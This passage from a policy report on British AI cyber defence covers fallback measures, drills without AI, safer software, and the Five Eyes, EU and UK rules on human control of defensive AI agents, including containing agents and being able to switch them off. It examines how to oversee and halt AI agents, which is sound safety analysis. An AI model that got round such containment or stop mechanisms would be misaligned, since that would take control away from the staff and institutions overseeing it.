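| A second supplier | One supplier failing or withdrawing its model | A government restricts both suppliers, or both models miss the same attack |
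| A model on the organisation's own computers | Losing outside access | The model is too weak, or the attack disables those computers |
| Drills without AI | Learning during a crisis that manual procedures do not work | There are far more alerts than staff |
| Regular practice without AI | Loss of skill | There are too few practised staff |

The Hugging Face investigation in July is the best test so far of a locally run model, although the company already had suitable machines and specialists. A local model can also help contain an AI agent. According to Turner, the strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction uses a local model and allows no outside network access.

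*UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British minister said it was too risky for the country to rely entirely on technology built overseas. British-made AI would reduce that risk, but it would not help staff who had forgotten how to work without AI.

Drills address this and can take little time. If each of 20 analysts worked one four-hour shift a month without AI, the team would spend 960 hours a year on drills, or about 3% of its time. The AI could keep running in the background, with a supervisor ready to put it back in use if a real attack began. Ghanem suggests recording how many planted faults people catch unaided and how long they take to halt the system.

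Neither Ghanem nor Kang and colleagues report results from such drills. There is some evidence from organisations that lost their ordinary computers. When ransomware struck the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in 2019, staff ran some of its plants by hand. That is encouraging for a hospital that might have to treat patients using paper records, but it is weak evidence that a security team could keep out an AI-driven attacker without AI.

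A hospital may therefore find it easier to work offline for a few days than to defend its network by hand. It would need printed instructions, spare equipment and people who know the routine. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a recovery plan may depend on the infrastructure it is supposed to replace. This would happen if the only copy of the instructions were on the hospital's network.

### Software that needs less defending

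Safer software reduces how often people have to choose between letting an AI respond quickly and waiting for a person to decide. Some programming languages prevent memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data in the wrong place. Microsoft said in 2019 that such errors made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year. Code written in these languages could avoid most of these errors without an AI monitoring it.

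Formal verification goes further by proving that a program meets its specification. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers needed about 20 person-years to verify fewer than 10,000 lines of code, so few organisations could have put the same effort into their own software. AI that writes proofs could make this much less work.

Proofs have gaps that attackers can look for. As Ghanem points out, the seL4 proof relies on assumptions about the hardware, the start-up code and the compiler, which translates the program for the machine. Other tools find only particular kinds of flaw. A fuzzer, which feeds a program unusual inputs, can reveal crashes but may miss a data leak that doesn't cause a crash.

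Verified code also cannot stop an intruder who has a valid password, because the program would do exactly what its specification allows for that user. Even perfect code might not have stopped the deception behind the Binance theft. Organisations will still need ongoing defence against deception and stolen credentials.

Safer software adds no delay during an attack, but it may take years to put in place. An organisation can begin with easier steps, such as taking services it does not need off the internet so that attackers cannot break in through them. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC advised this in December.

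### Rules on human control

The most detailed official advice comes from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which published it on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). They tell organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk tasks and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. They also say that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and that a person must approve any high-impact action.

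Two recommendations from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners fit cyber defence poorly. The first is that an uncertain agent should stop and ask a person. This is safe for an agent that pays invoices, but a defensive agent that stops may leave an intruder free to continue. A brief, reversible measure, such as slowing the suspicious traffic, would be a better default. The second is to let several agents jointly approve actions of moderate risk, which adds little protection if the agents make the same mistakes.

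The advice is voluntary. In a blog post that New Business reprinted, the NCSC adds that organisations should decide who can stop an agent before connecting it to real systems, and should give those people reasons to intervene. An analyst who expects to be punished for every unnecessary shutdown will hesitate to stop an agent, even with the formal authority to do so.

As Ghanem summarises it, the EU's AI Act legally requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively, intervene or halt it, and stay aware of automation bias. But much defensive AI may not be covered. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble also says that components meant solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure, which would otherwise make them high-risk.

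Britain is trying to promote both human control of AI and autonomous defence. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always retain control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should serve the public good. The announcement also mentions £500 million for purposes including AI-powered cyber defences.

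The two policies are consistent in principle. Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, and the guardrails do not require a person to approve every action. People would satisfy the guardrails if they set limits on what the system may do, watched the results and could stop it. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, Cyber Shield's functions include assurance that its defensive AI is safe and reliable.

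Making them consistent in practice will be harder. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the day before Burnham spoke, the AI Security Institute had written to him that there was no known way to ensure that a model always acts as its developers intend. Yet Cyber Shield is supposed to make significant changes to live systems, well beyond the low-risk tasks that the NCSC and its partners recommend for agents today. Agents can also act so fast that people can often step in only afterward, so human control depends on being able to undo what an agent did.

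Cyber Shield can therefore meet Burnham's standard only if its agents stick to reversible actions and the organisations they protect can switch them off. Its published list of functions does not include recovery, which those organisations would need to cope with switching the agents off. The government plans to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December. The plan could bring Cyber Shield closer to that standard by limiting what the agents may do without approval and requiring hospitals, water companies and other essential services to practise working without them.
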